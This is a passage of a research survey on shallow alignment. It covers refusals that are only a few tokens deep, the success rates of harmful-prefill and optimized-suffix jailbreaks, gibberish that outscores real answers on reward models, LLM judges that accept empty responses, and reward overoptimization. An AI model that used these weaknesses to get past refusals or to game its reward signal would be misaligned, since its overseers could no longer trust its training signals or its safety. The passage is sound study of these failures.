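where answer′ belongs to a different instruction picked at random. The pretrained Llama model ranked the right answer higher 80.4% of the time, and the instruction-trained version 77.4%. This is an easy test, because the right answer to a question about tiramisu will usually mention tiramisu and the other one won't. It shows that the pairing exists before instruction training, but not that the model grasps what a user wants.

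The model trained on poems still answered some requests in prose, such as a question about how US states got their names. The model trained on mathematics used its training style for requests that resembled school problems. For other requests, it mostly just added the marker its dataset uses for final answers. The model trained on chess, by contrast, answered nearly every request with chess moves, perhaps because games begin in so few ways.

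The hand-written rules involve no training at all. At each step they assign a score $r(w)$ to every token $w$, and the model's probabilities change to

$$P_{\text{new}}(w) \propto P_{\text{pretrained}}(w)\, e^{r(w)}.$$

1. The score of the token that ends the reply rises steadily with the reply's length.
2. Fifteen tokens get fixed scores. Angle brackets, "I", "We", "What" and "should" become less likely, while an exclamation mark and the marks for lists and headings become more likely.
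3. Every token already in the reply loses 1.5 points.

The score for "I" is −5, which divides its odds by about 150 relative to a token with a score of zero. Hewitt and colleagues had noticed that pretrained models often begin mistaken refusals with "I" or "We". After 100 tokens, the score for ending the reply is 6, which multiplies its odds by about 400. Dropping any one of the rules reduced the win rate to between 10% and 16%.

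None of the rules refers to what the user asked, so the model's ability to fit its replies to requests must come from pretraining. Still, the adjusted model lost three out of four comparisons, and many of its answers were merely coherent. Llama's pretraining data may also have contained instructions with answers. This is less of a concern for OLMo, whose developers did not deliberately include any.

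### Unreadable instructions with normal answers

Duan and colleagues tested whether a model learns more from unreadable instructions than from blank ones. They had GPT-4 shorten the 1,000 LIMA instructions, searched for an unreadable version of each, and trained models on these versions paired with the original answers. For comparison, they trained the same models on the readable short instructions, on random tokens, and on blank instructions, which show how far a model can get without any. The table gives overall averages on MixEval, a collection of questions with known answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

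| Instructions used in training | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 0.557 | 0.605 | 0.760 |
| Unreadable | 0.547 | 0.605 | 0.748 |
| Random tokens | 0.499 | 0.526 | 0.627 |
| Empty | 0.516 | 0.582 | 0.631 |

Comparing only the first two rows would prove very little, because all four versions have the same answers and a model can learn much of what it needs from those. Unreadable instructions might have matched readable ones even if they contributed nothing. The empty row shows the score from answers alone, and the random row shows whether arbitrary text in the instruction's place helps. On Llama-3-70B, readable instructions added 0.129 to the empty score and unreadable ones added 0.117, about 91% as much. The unreadable strings must therefore contain information that connects them to their answers.

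That information could come from the leftover English words, because this experiment had no version with the same words shuffled. The random row may also overstate the benefit of a meaningful instruction, because pairing good answers with random tokens could teach a model that requests don't predict answers. On Llama-3-8B, the advantage came entirely from questions that require a free-form answer. On multiple-choice questions, the models trained with random and empty instructions scored 0.563 and 0.579, while the model trained with readable ones scored 0.545.

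Models can also get better at reading such strings. Duan and colleagues trained four models on unreadable versions of school mathematics problems. The models then solved an average of 31.8% of new unreadable problems, compared with 20.6% when they were trained on readable problems instead. But training on unreadable mathematics did not match training on readable mathematics in general.

### Refusals a few tokens deep

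Safety training seems to add even less than the rest of instruction training. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared chat models with their pretrained versions on harmful answers that another model had written. At each position, they measured the KL divergence between the two models' next-token predictions, given the request and the harmful answer so far. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model continued it much as the pretrained model would.

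Pretrained models usually behave safely if their replies begin with a refusal. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of harmful requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began its replies with an apology and the start of a refusal. Text that opens by declining usually goes on without helping, and a model can learn that pattern from ordinary text.

One can split the probability of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ into its first token and the rest:

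$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\; P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Suppose both factors are 0.9, so that their product is 0.81. If training cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged, the product falls to 0.0009. A suffix then only has to restore the first factor, and many suffix searches optimize for this by looking for strings that make an agreeable opening likely.

Qi and colleagues explain why training affects only the opening of a reply. People who write example answers don't start helping with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the model receives scores for its own replies. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the middle of a harmful answer, so training has few chances to correct one.

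To test whether deeper training helps, researchers trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests. About half of the training replies began with part of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal, and the rest were ordinary refusals. To keep the model useful, the researchers also trained it on harmless requests paired with its own earlier answers.

| Test | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
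|---|---|---|
| Reply begun with 5 tokens of a harmful answer | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Reply begun with 40 tokens of a harmful answer | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimized suffix, first set of requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimized suffix, second set of requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |

The model's usefulness on ordinary requests barely changed. Deeper training almost eliminated the failures that start from a harmful opening, but suffixes still succeeded nearly one time in five. Shallow refusals thus explain much, but not all, of the suffixes' success. Some of the improvement may also come from extra practice at refusing.

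How far into an unsafe reply a model keeps suppressing tokens depends on the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models on preferences in stages and measured how strongly they suppressed each token of an unsafe reply. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, suppression averaged 9.0 after staged training and 3.3 after standard preference training.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds to the evidence that models can detect harm while they comply. The researchers took the template tokens that normally open a reply and inserted them partway through replies. Activations at these tokens distinguished harmful replies from harmless ones much more clearly than activations at the reply's own tokens, and the distinction became clearer as the reply grew longer. The growing amount of harmful text may explain this trend, but the result suggests that a model can still detect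 harm after its safety training has stopped affecting what it writes.

### How much information training adds

The LIMA hypothesis is disputed partly because "superficial" is vague. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that a model's style and formatting stopped improving after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but its reasoning on mathematics and multi-step questions kept improving with more. Training after pretraining could also help a model use facts newer than its pretraining data. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to measure how much of what alignment teaches is superficial. It counted as superficial only what a model can gain from changes to its output layer, and found that such changes were not enough for reasoning tasks.

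Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, proposed a measure that doesn't depend on the kind of change. Let $\theta$ be a model's weights, $T$ a task and $\delta$ a target score. The complexity of the task, given the model, is the length of the shortest program $P$ that uses the model to reach the target:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

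The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, but the length of any program that works gives an upper limit. On school mathematics, a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, the size of a short paragraph) raised the pretrained Olmo 3 model with 32 billion weights to 72.2%, while none of the pretrained models tested scored above 30% unaided.

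Later training greatly shortened the program needed for good performance. The pretrained Olmo 3 model with 7 billion weights needed a program of about 5 million bits to get its best mathematics score. After the full training that follows pretraining, making the program longer than 10,000 bits made almost no difference to the score. But that training included practice material for the same test, which may explain part of the effect.

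Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to the critics that a model can reach a high score with little data, even if reaching its best score takes far more. This version of the hypothesis is easier to defend, but it is weaker than Zhou and colleagues' claim that models learn their abilities "almost entirely" in pretraining.

A short program also isn't necessarily superficial in the everyday sense. The rule "Refuse if the user means to hurt someone" takes very few bits, but a model can apply it only if it has already learned a great deal.

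### Reinforcement learning on reasoning

Several recent experiments suggest that style accounts for a surprising share of the improvement from reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. This is the kind of training most likely to add a real ability, since a change of style should not solve a mathematics problem.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, in effect ran a modern version of the test with misleading examples. They trained a model with about a billion weights on worked solutions to school mathematics problems, some of them deliberately made wrong. The model solved 43.6% of new problems within two attempts after training on correct solutions, and 13.8% after training on wholly corrupted ones. After reinforcement learning, both versions reached about 60%. A model first trained on just eight three-line examples of false addition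 reached 69.3% after reinforcement learning, while one given no examples reached only 35.0%. The examples taught the layout of a solution, and the success of reinforcement learning did not depend on whether their reasoning was correct. The experiment covered only one small model and one kind of problem.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, got a similar improvement without any further training. They began a pretrained Olmo 3 model's replies with a full stop, two line breaks and the word "Okay". Its accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version trained by reinforcement learning. "Okay" opened 83% of the artificial reasoning examples in a late part of the model's pretraining data. When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of that data and retrained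 the model, "Chicken" also became an effective opening. It gave 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% after the same training on unedited data. The retrained model still used "chicken" to mean a bird or food in other contexts.

This is unusually direct evidence that a cue with no relevant meaning can control a meaningful ability. Like "nobody" in the sentence task, the cue works because of what it appeared with in training. Wang and colleagues also found that different openings changed how often a pretrained model refused and how well it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones.

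The opening matters less on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. A pretrained model with 4 billion weights solved 10.0% of them on a single attempt, and its counterpart trained by reinforcement learning solved 19.3%. Making the pretrained model begin with "Alright" recovered 35% of the difference. In another test, the pretrained model wrote most of each reply, but the trained model supplied the token wherever the two models' choices differed. This changed only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the difference. Inserting words such as "Wait" by a fixed rule did not have the same benefit. The trained model therefore contributes many small choices that depend on the problem, and each one changes what the pretrained model writes next.

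In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked a small model's features through training. The features that grew stronger were mainly for formatting, such as breaks between steps. Directly strengthening these features recovered about 80% of the improvement, much of which came from putting answers where the automatic checker could find them. But over 2,000 further training steps, the share of problems the model solved regardless of format rose from 30.0% to 40.8%.

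There is a mathematical reason why ordinary reinforcement learning may struggle to go beyond what a model can already do. A common method has the model attempt each problem several times and gives attempt $i$ a reward $r_i$ of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The attempt then affects training in proportion to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma + \epsilon},$$

where $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards for that problem, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If every attempt fails, every $A_i$ is zero and the rewards teach the model nothing. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts will fail all of eight attempts 99.2% of the time. Shallow refusals have a similar cause, since there too the model rarely produces the text from which it would need to learn.

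Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome this limit. They found problems at the edge of a model's ability, trained the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Three rounds of this raised the share of problems that a model could solve at least once in 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

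The superficial account therefore doesn't hold for every kind of training, although the new solutions here came partly from the teacher. Success within 256 attempts is an imperfect measure of ability, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. The reinforcement learning experiments used models with at most 14 billion weights, and longer training of larger models may add more abilities.

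### What a trigger defeats

If safety training mostly adds a thin layer of selection on top of abilities from pretraining, a suffix that stops a refusal overcomes the selection and leaves those abilities intact. The replies are evidence of this, because researchers usually count an attack as successful only if the model gives the help the user asked for, and a model that had lost track of the request could not do that reliably. A suffix's success is therefore little evidence that the model misunderstood the request, and may even require that the model understood it.

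The selection can still depend on meaningless features. In the "chicken" experiment, an arbitrary word decided whether the model used its ability to reason, while the ability worked as before. A meaningless string could likewise change whether the model refuses, even though the model represents the request correctly. The second step of the argument from gibberish to values would then be true of the mechanism that chooses between refusing and helping, but the third step, that the model doesn't grasp what users intend, would not follow.

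This defence covers only what the model learned before instruction training. It gives no reason to think that the training taught the model to act on what users intend, and the experiments with blank instructions and hand-written rules suggest that a model can appear to follow instructions without being taught to act on users' intent.

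## Reward models that prefer gibberish to good answers

Training can teach a model to act on what people want only if the training signal tracks what people want. When developers train an assistant on human preferences, that signal usually comes from a reward model, a second neural network that scores answers by predicting which ones people prefer. That prediction is its only task, so it is the most direct case of a learned stand-in for what people value. Because a reward model reads text, researchers can search for strings that raise its score, just as they search for strings that stop an assistant from refusing.

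### How comparisons become a score

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number. They also collect comparisons, in which a person or another model reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard formula that connects scores with comparisons. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to request $x$, the predicted probability that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

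$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}.$$

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 points raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 88%. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average of $\log(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}})$ over all comparisons, where $r$ is an answer's score. For a single comparison, this error is 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 points and 2.13 when it trails by 2.

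Only differences between scores matter, so a score of 17 means nothing by itself. The comparisons constrain scores only for the kinds of answers they include. If no comparison included a page of jumbled symbols and a sensible answer, the score of such a page depends entirely on how the network generalises.

The assistant then writes answers to many requests, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that an assistant trained this way may drift far from its starting point and exploit weaknesses of the reward model. Developers therefore commonly subtract a penalty for drifting, and train the assistant $\pi$ to maximise

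$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the assistant before this training and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible assistant under this objective writes each answer with a probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the danger with a request that has three possible answers. The reward model weights an answer's true quality at 60% and an irrelevant feature at 40%. If only the worst answer has that feature, the numbers are as follows.

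| Answer | True quality | Score | Share before training | Share with $\beta = 0.1$ | Share with $\beta = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.54 | 49% | 78% | 14% |
| Mediocre | 0.6 | 0.36 | 49% | 13% | 0% |
| Bad | 0.4 | 0.64 | 2% | 9% | 86% |

Average quality rises from 0.74 to 0.82 under the stronger penalty and falls to 0.47 under the weaker one. The score tracks quality well for the two answers the assistant usually writes, but not for a rare third answer that becomes common under the weaker penalty.

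### Gibberish that outscores GPT-5

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, searched for meaningless text that would score highly on two reward models from the developer Skywork, one built on Llama 3.1 and the other on Qwen3. The search had access only to the models' scores. They ran it in two settings, called A and B here, and tested eight pieces of gibberish for each of 100 requests. They compared the gibberish with GPT-5's answers to the same requests and with random strings of 2,048 tokens.

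| Text scored | Llama-based model: average score | Beats GPT-5's answer | Qwen-based model: average score | Beats GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | +17.48 | | +8.12 | |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1.0% |
| Gibberish, setting A | +33.64 | 97.6% | +16.86 | 97.9% |
| Gibberish, setting B | +43.78 | 100% | +14.81 | 92.9% |

For a request to write a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, the Llama-based model gave GPT-5's story 30.63 points and a jumble of repeated programming terms, punctuation and scraps of several languages 43.75. In setting B, such nonsense led GPT-5's answers by an average of 26.3 points. Under the preference formula, a lead that large means that people would choose GPT-5's answer about four times in a trillion. We shouldn't take that figure literally, since the model never learned to make accurate predictions about such text, but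 it shows that the scores don't reflect any uncertainty.

The reward models generally give gibberish low scores but fail on particular strings that a search has to find. Random tokens, used as a control, scored low. Gibberish produced as in setting B, but not yet optimized, scored even lower on the Llama-based model, averaging −18.15, and beat GPT-5's answer only 1.1% of the time. These results rule out the simplest explanation for the failures, that the reward models score anything unfamiliar highly.

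The control does not show why those strings work. As in the image experiments, a large gap between random and optimized inputs could come from either non-robust features or a fault. The comparison with GPT-5 is also somewhat uneven, because GPT-5 did not write its answers to score well on these reward models. An equally hard search among readable answers might also find some with very high scores.

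Zhang and colleagues also cut the gibberish from setting A to different lengths to see how length affects the Llama-based model's score. The shortest pieces got negative scores, and longer ones got modest positive scores. At 1,792 tokens the average was about 7, well below GPT-5's. With the last 256 tokens included, it jumped to more than 30.

They suggest that the high score needs a sufficiently long sequence. However, cutting text short also removes its ending, which may matter more than the length. The search rewarded only complete strings, so it didn't optimize the earlier parts to score well by themselves. Removing 256 tokens from the beginning instead would help separate the two explanations. Either way, the score doesn't rise steadily as the text gets longer, which counts against a simple sum of many small cues spread evenly through the string.

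### Why a high rank gave no warning

The Llama-based model had come first on RewardBench 2, a test that Malik and colleagues built to be harder than earlier ones. For most of the test's 1,865 requests, a reward model must score the one correct answer above three others. The Llama-based model averaged 84.1 points over the test's six parts, and the Qwen-based one 78.4. The Llama-based model scored 98.4% on the part that checks whether reward models can tell good answers from off-topic ones, yet it preferred gibberish to a story about a girl and her dog.

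The two results are compatible because they concern different texts. All the answers in RewardBench 2 come from 20 language models or from people, so the test measures average accuracy on text that someone might plausibly write. A search looks for the highest score among all possible strings. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, there are more than $10^{10{,}000}$ strings of 2,048 tokens, so results on a few thousand sensible answers are almost no evidence of the highest score among all those strings.

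Benchmark results are an imperfect guide even to ordinary use. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 answers, and scores on their test correlated strongly with the quality of the picks (0.87). But when they used 17 reward models to train assistants, they could use the scores to identify poor reward models but not the best ones. Some high-scoring reward models gave bad results because they started from a different trained version of Llama 3.1 than the assistant did. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

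### Readable answers that score too high

Researchers knew that reward models overrate some readable answers long before anyone tried gibberish. Zhang and colleagues summarise earlier studies which found that reward models favour flattery, answers that merely look correct, and long answers regardless of quality. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models on 1,203 pairs, each matching a good answer with one that exploits a known weakness. The reward models failed severely on some of the 13 kinds of weakness covered.

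A reward model can learn to score longer answers higher if the longer answer is usually the better one in its training comparisons, because length then helps predict which answer is better. This cue fails when an assistant pads its answers to raise its score. Removing one such cue may not help much, though. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the assistant on comparisons without a separate reward model. Quality still declined when training went too far, even with a correction for length.

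Reward models sometimes reward answers with no content. Developers increasingly use a language model as a judge to decide whether a response is right, given the question and the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered a weakness in such judges when one of their training runs collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and wrote only short openings that announced a solution, and the judge kept marking them correct.

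They then gave various judges ten empty responses, such as a blank space, a single punctuation mark or a heading with nothing below it. Averaged over five sets of questions, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of these responses as correct, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6%, Claude 4 Sonnet 12.4% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. As with the reward models, good performance on ordinary answers did not rule out this failure. Qwen2.5-72B agreed closely with human judges on real responses, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

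When Zhao and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-72B only the response and the correct answer, without the question, its error rate on school mathematics fell from 87.6% to zero. When the judge could see the question, it may have been solving the problem itself and comparing its own solution, instead of the response, with the correct answer. That would also help explain why the largest Qwen judges made this mistake more often than mid-sized ones. But leaving out the question reduced the error rate on broader reasoning questions only from 62.3% to 50.1%, so this can't be the whole explanation.

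### Whether gibberish is the same problem

All these failures occur because developers fit a score to a limited set of answers and then rely on it for others. Some cases fall between padded answers and pure gibberish, and there is no obvious point between the two where a new kind of failure begins. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a model to find bad answers that three leading reward models overrated. One reward model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the request, another to answers without punctuation, and the third to long texts with gibberish in the middle.

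The features that cause these failures may still be of different kinds. People also like length and flattery, so the comparisons train a reward model to favour them, and more comparisons of the same sort would only strengthen that preference. No one would choose the jumble of programming terms over the story, so its score can't reflect a preference in the data for that kind of text. The low scores of random strings also show that the reward models had learned to mark down most nonsense.

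A cue that reward models learn from shared human preferences should fool several of them. Bukharin and colleagues found that their bad answers transferred weakly at most between reward models, and not at all between two from the same company, Nvidia. This suggests that many weaknesses that only a search would find are specific to one network. Scoring the gibberish made for the Llama-based model with the Qwen-based one, and vice versa, would directly test whether the same is true of pure nonsense.

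The length of the string also seems to matter. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. In the two models whose rankings they discuss most closely, the highest-scoring single-token answers were meaningful words such as "love", "wonder" and "freedom". Fragments of computer code ranked near the bottom in one of these models.

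In the same rankings, both models placed words for minority groups, including "homosexuals", near the bottom. This failure concerns values much more directly than the problems with gibberish do, and fixing those problems would not fix it. Christian and colleagues suggest that such words often appear in the rejected answers of training comparisons, which teaches reward models to mark down the words themselves.

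It therefore seems best to treat gibberish as a separate weakness with the same origin. Readable failures often show what a reward model wrongly learned from the comparisons. The model can also be badly wrong about text on which it learned very little from them, as the gibberish shows.

### How far ordinary training goes

Zhang and colleagues switched off the penalty for drifting from the starting point. One could object that ordinary training would never reach such strings, so the result has little to do with how developers build assistants.

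Training can go wrong without them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how this happens by letting a large reward model play the part of the human judges. They used its preferences to train smaller reward models, trained assistants on the smaller models' scores, and checked the results with the large one. Its score, the true score in this experiment, first rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting point, the true score followed the curve

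$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants for a given reward model, and $\beta$ here has nothing to do with the penalty. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, for example, the true score peaks at a divergence of 7.4 nats and is back where it started at 55 nats. Larger reward models delayed the decline. The penalty acted much like stopping the training early, and did not give a better true score at the same distance.

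Gao and colleagues call the decline overoptimization. They did not expect their curves to apply when a model actively manipulates its reward model, since their models were too weak to do so.

How far training can safely go depends on the number of comparisons, according to Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their mathematical model, the true quality of answers varies with standard deviation $\sigma$, the reward model learns from $M$ comparisons, and training may move the assistant by at most $K$ nats. A fraction $p$ of all possible answers is relevant to a given request. The gain in true quality is then at most

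$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

Even if every answer is relevant ($p = 1$), a thousand comparisons support a divergence of only 7.6 nats and a gain of 3.9 standard deviations. A million comparisons support 14.5 nats and a gain of 5.4. Diverging further adds nothing and risks overoptimization. The model treats the quality of each answer as independent of the others, which is too pessimistic for real networks. But with up to 300,000 comparisons and a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, a curve of this form accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in results.

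By this standard, gibberish is very far from a chat model's ordinary answers. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for 133-token strings that scored highly on a smaller reward model. A chat model gave their best string a probability of about $e^{-1340}$. If that model were changed to write the string in 1% of its replies, it would diverge from the original by 13.35 nats, and its average score would rise by only 0.026. With the same divergence, it could instead give the best of about 1.7 million ordinary answers every time.

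The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues found offers a much larger reward, so the penalty might not be enough to exclude it. Malik and colleagues used a penalty of $\beta = 0.05$ when they trained assistants. At that strength, a gain of 26.3 points would offset the penalty for 526 nats, or about a quarter of a nat for each of 2,048 tokens. To stay within that limit, the assistant before training would have to give the gibberish tokens an average probability of about 77%. That is impossible for random symbols, but much of this gibberish is repetitive, and language models predict repetition well.

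A greater obstacle is that the assistant would first have to find the string. Reinforcement learning only reinforces what a model writes, and an assistant that starts with sensible answers practically never writes pages of jumbled symbols, whereas the search by Zhang and colleagues started from gibberish. When Bukharin and colleagues trained assistants for three times the optimal duration, the damage was much milder. People confirmed that the reward model had favoured the worse answer in only 18% to 24% of cases. In a related test, the overtrained assistant often still wrote good answers, with quirks such as too much formatting.

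We should therefore expect ordinary training to produce failures close to ordinary text, as in the collapsed run of Zhao and colleagues. Many sensible solutions begin with the phrases that the judge wrongly rewarded, so the model only had to stop after the opening. As it collapsed, the model diverged sharply from its starting point.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent large-scale training drops the penalty because a model may have to move far from its starting point to reason better. It adds that the penalty only limits the harm a bad score can do, without correcting the score.

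Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose one answer in a million is worthless but scores 1,000 points. An assistant that gives such answers 0.1% of the time gains about 1 point on average, with a divergence of only about 0.006 nats. It could score higher while seeming almost unchanged and being no more useful. The two reward models they examined mostly did not show this pattern, though the evidence for one of them was ambiguous on random text.

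The objection succeeds against the claim that ordinary training will produce assistants that write gibberish. It is a weaker defense of the reward model as a stand-in for human values, because the restraint is needed where the score can't be trusted. Developers also use reward models to filter training data. In that use, the models may score text from any source, and no penalty keeps the text close to a starting point.

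### Training reward models on their own failures

The most obvious repair is to train a reward model to give lower scores to the bad answers it overrates. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such answers to the training comparisons, each paired with a better answer, and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then searched for the new model's failures and repeated the process. After two rounds, their search found no more failures.

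Assistants trained with the repaired reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. The repair did not hurt the reward model's accuracy on ordinary answers, and its score on the original RewardBench rose from 83.3 to 84.0. The best assistant was only slightly better than before, so the main benefit was that training went wrong later. The procedure took three times as much computing, and adding many more bad answers made the results worse, perhaps because the answers were too similar.

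Zhao and colleagues got an even clearer result for judges with a simpler method. They took 20,000 solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these fragments as wrong, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The resulting judge accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average, compared with 1.1% for a judge trained without the fragments and 12.6% for the model both started from. Its agreement with people stayed about the same. The fragments included none of the ten test responses, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of phrases to reject.

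*HARVE* reports that reward models can also become more robust without retraining. The method uses a small set of matched good and bad answers to find and reduce the models' sensitivity to the relevant features. Across eight reward models, it worked better than further training and preserved their general ability.

These repairs address failures that researchers already know how to find, and all of them involve text that is at least partly readable. Zhang and colleagues propose training on their gibberish too, but leave this to future work. When one search stops finding failures after two rounds, a search with a different objective may still find some, as Nakkiran's image experiments suggest.

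Comparing several reward models may catch some of what such training misses. Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with the quality of ordinary answers (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 among the bad answers their search had produced. Part of the stronger correlation comes from the search itself, which looked for answers on which the two models disagreed. Comparing models would also miss a bad answer that all of them scored highly.

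## Arguments about what this means for learning human values

A reward model that scores gibberish above a good story does little harm if it never encounters gibberish. Pessimists about machine values expect a capable AI to find such inputs, because it will search for whatever its own judgement rates highest. Their critics accept that learned judgements contain errors, but deny that an AI with values would search for those errors.

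### The pessimistic argument

With its premises spelled out, the argument is this:

1. Training gives an AI a judgement of good and bad that agrees with people's judgement on ordinary cases and is wrong on some unusual ones.
2. Some of these errors rate a bad outcome above every good one.
3. A capable AI searches for whatever its judgement rates highest, and the search reaches unusual cases.
4. So the AI will settle on a bad outcome that it rates as excellent.

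*Ironing Out the Squiggles* (Davis, 2024) contrasts this with an older fear that programmers would leave something out when specifying human values. An AI that valued pleasant experience but had nothing like boredom might fill the universe with copies of one experience. Machine learning has made such omissions less likely. Image generators, for example, draw faces with nostrils although nobody programs them to. But a system can learn everything people care about and still misjudge cases unlike any it was trained on.

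Such errors can be very hard to notice. Davis describes an experiment in which Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to distinguish points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, one slightly larger than the other. After training on a million points, the network made no mistakes on 10 million new ones. Yet its boundary between the two classes was an ellipsoid that, along most of its axes, lay inside the smaller sphere or outside the larger one, so the network misclassified points there.

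A little algebra shows how this can happen. Suppose the network computes

$$s(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i x_i^2$$

and assigns a point to the smaller sphere if $s(x) < 1$. The spheres have radii 1 and 1.3, so the network is right everywhere only if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. Now take 500 dimensions and let half of the $\alpha_i$ be 0.4 and the other half 1.2, so that every one of them is wrong. At a random point on the smaller sphere, $s$ is close to the average of the $\alpha_i$, which is 0.8, with a standard deviation of about 0.025. An error would require a value of 1, eight standard deviations away, so the network misclassifies fewer than one random point in a trillion. But where the sphere meets an axis with $\alpha_i = 1.2$, the value of $s$ is 1.2 and the network is wrong. Random tests would never find that point, while a search could reach it by concentrating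 the point's length in a few coordinates.

How much search it takes to reach an error depends on how common errors are among the plans an AI considers. Suppose a fraction $q$ of these are bad plans that the AI rates above every good one. If it picks the best of $N$ independent plans, the chance that it picks a bad one is

$$1 - (1-q)^N.$$

When $q$ is one in a million, the chance is 0.001% for 10 plans, 1% for 10,000 and over 99.99% for 10 million. If the premises hold, searching harder eventually makes the AI's choices worse.

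There is a good deal of evidence that training favours simple functions, which tend to extend sensibly to new cases. This could make errors rarer than the number of possible functions suggests, but the sphere experiment shows the limits of this tendency. A sphere is a simpler boundary than an ellipsoid with a different width in every direction. A person would soon notice that every point lies at one of two distances from the centre, but the network did not learn this rule from a million examples.

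### Whether better training can remove the errors

In a 2018 exchange that Davis quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend), disagreed about whether such errors would last. Yudkowsky expected networks trained on human labels to match the labels on the whole but to keep "weird squiggles", special inputs on which they go wrong. He thought no realistic amount of computing power would remove these. Christiano's best guess was that classifying every slightly altered picture correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them. Given enough of both, he thought adversarial training would probably work.

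Christiano also argued that if a system generates unusual inputs itself, developers can train it on those inputs and keep doing so as they change. He added that the system has to avoid irreversible mistakes, and can leave a wide margin around them, but doesn't have to match human judgement everywhere. He put the chance that alignment would scale well with AI's capabilities at more than one in three, and believed Yudkowsky put it below one in ten.

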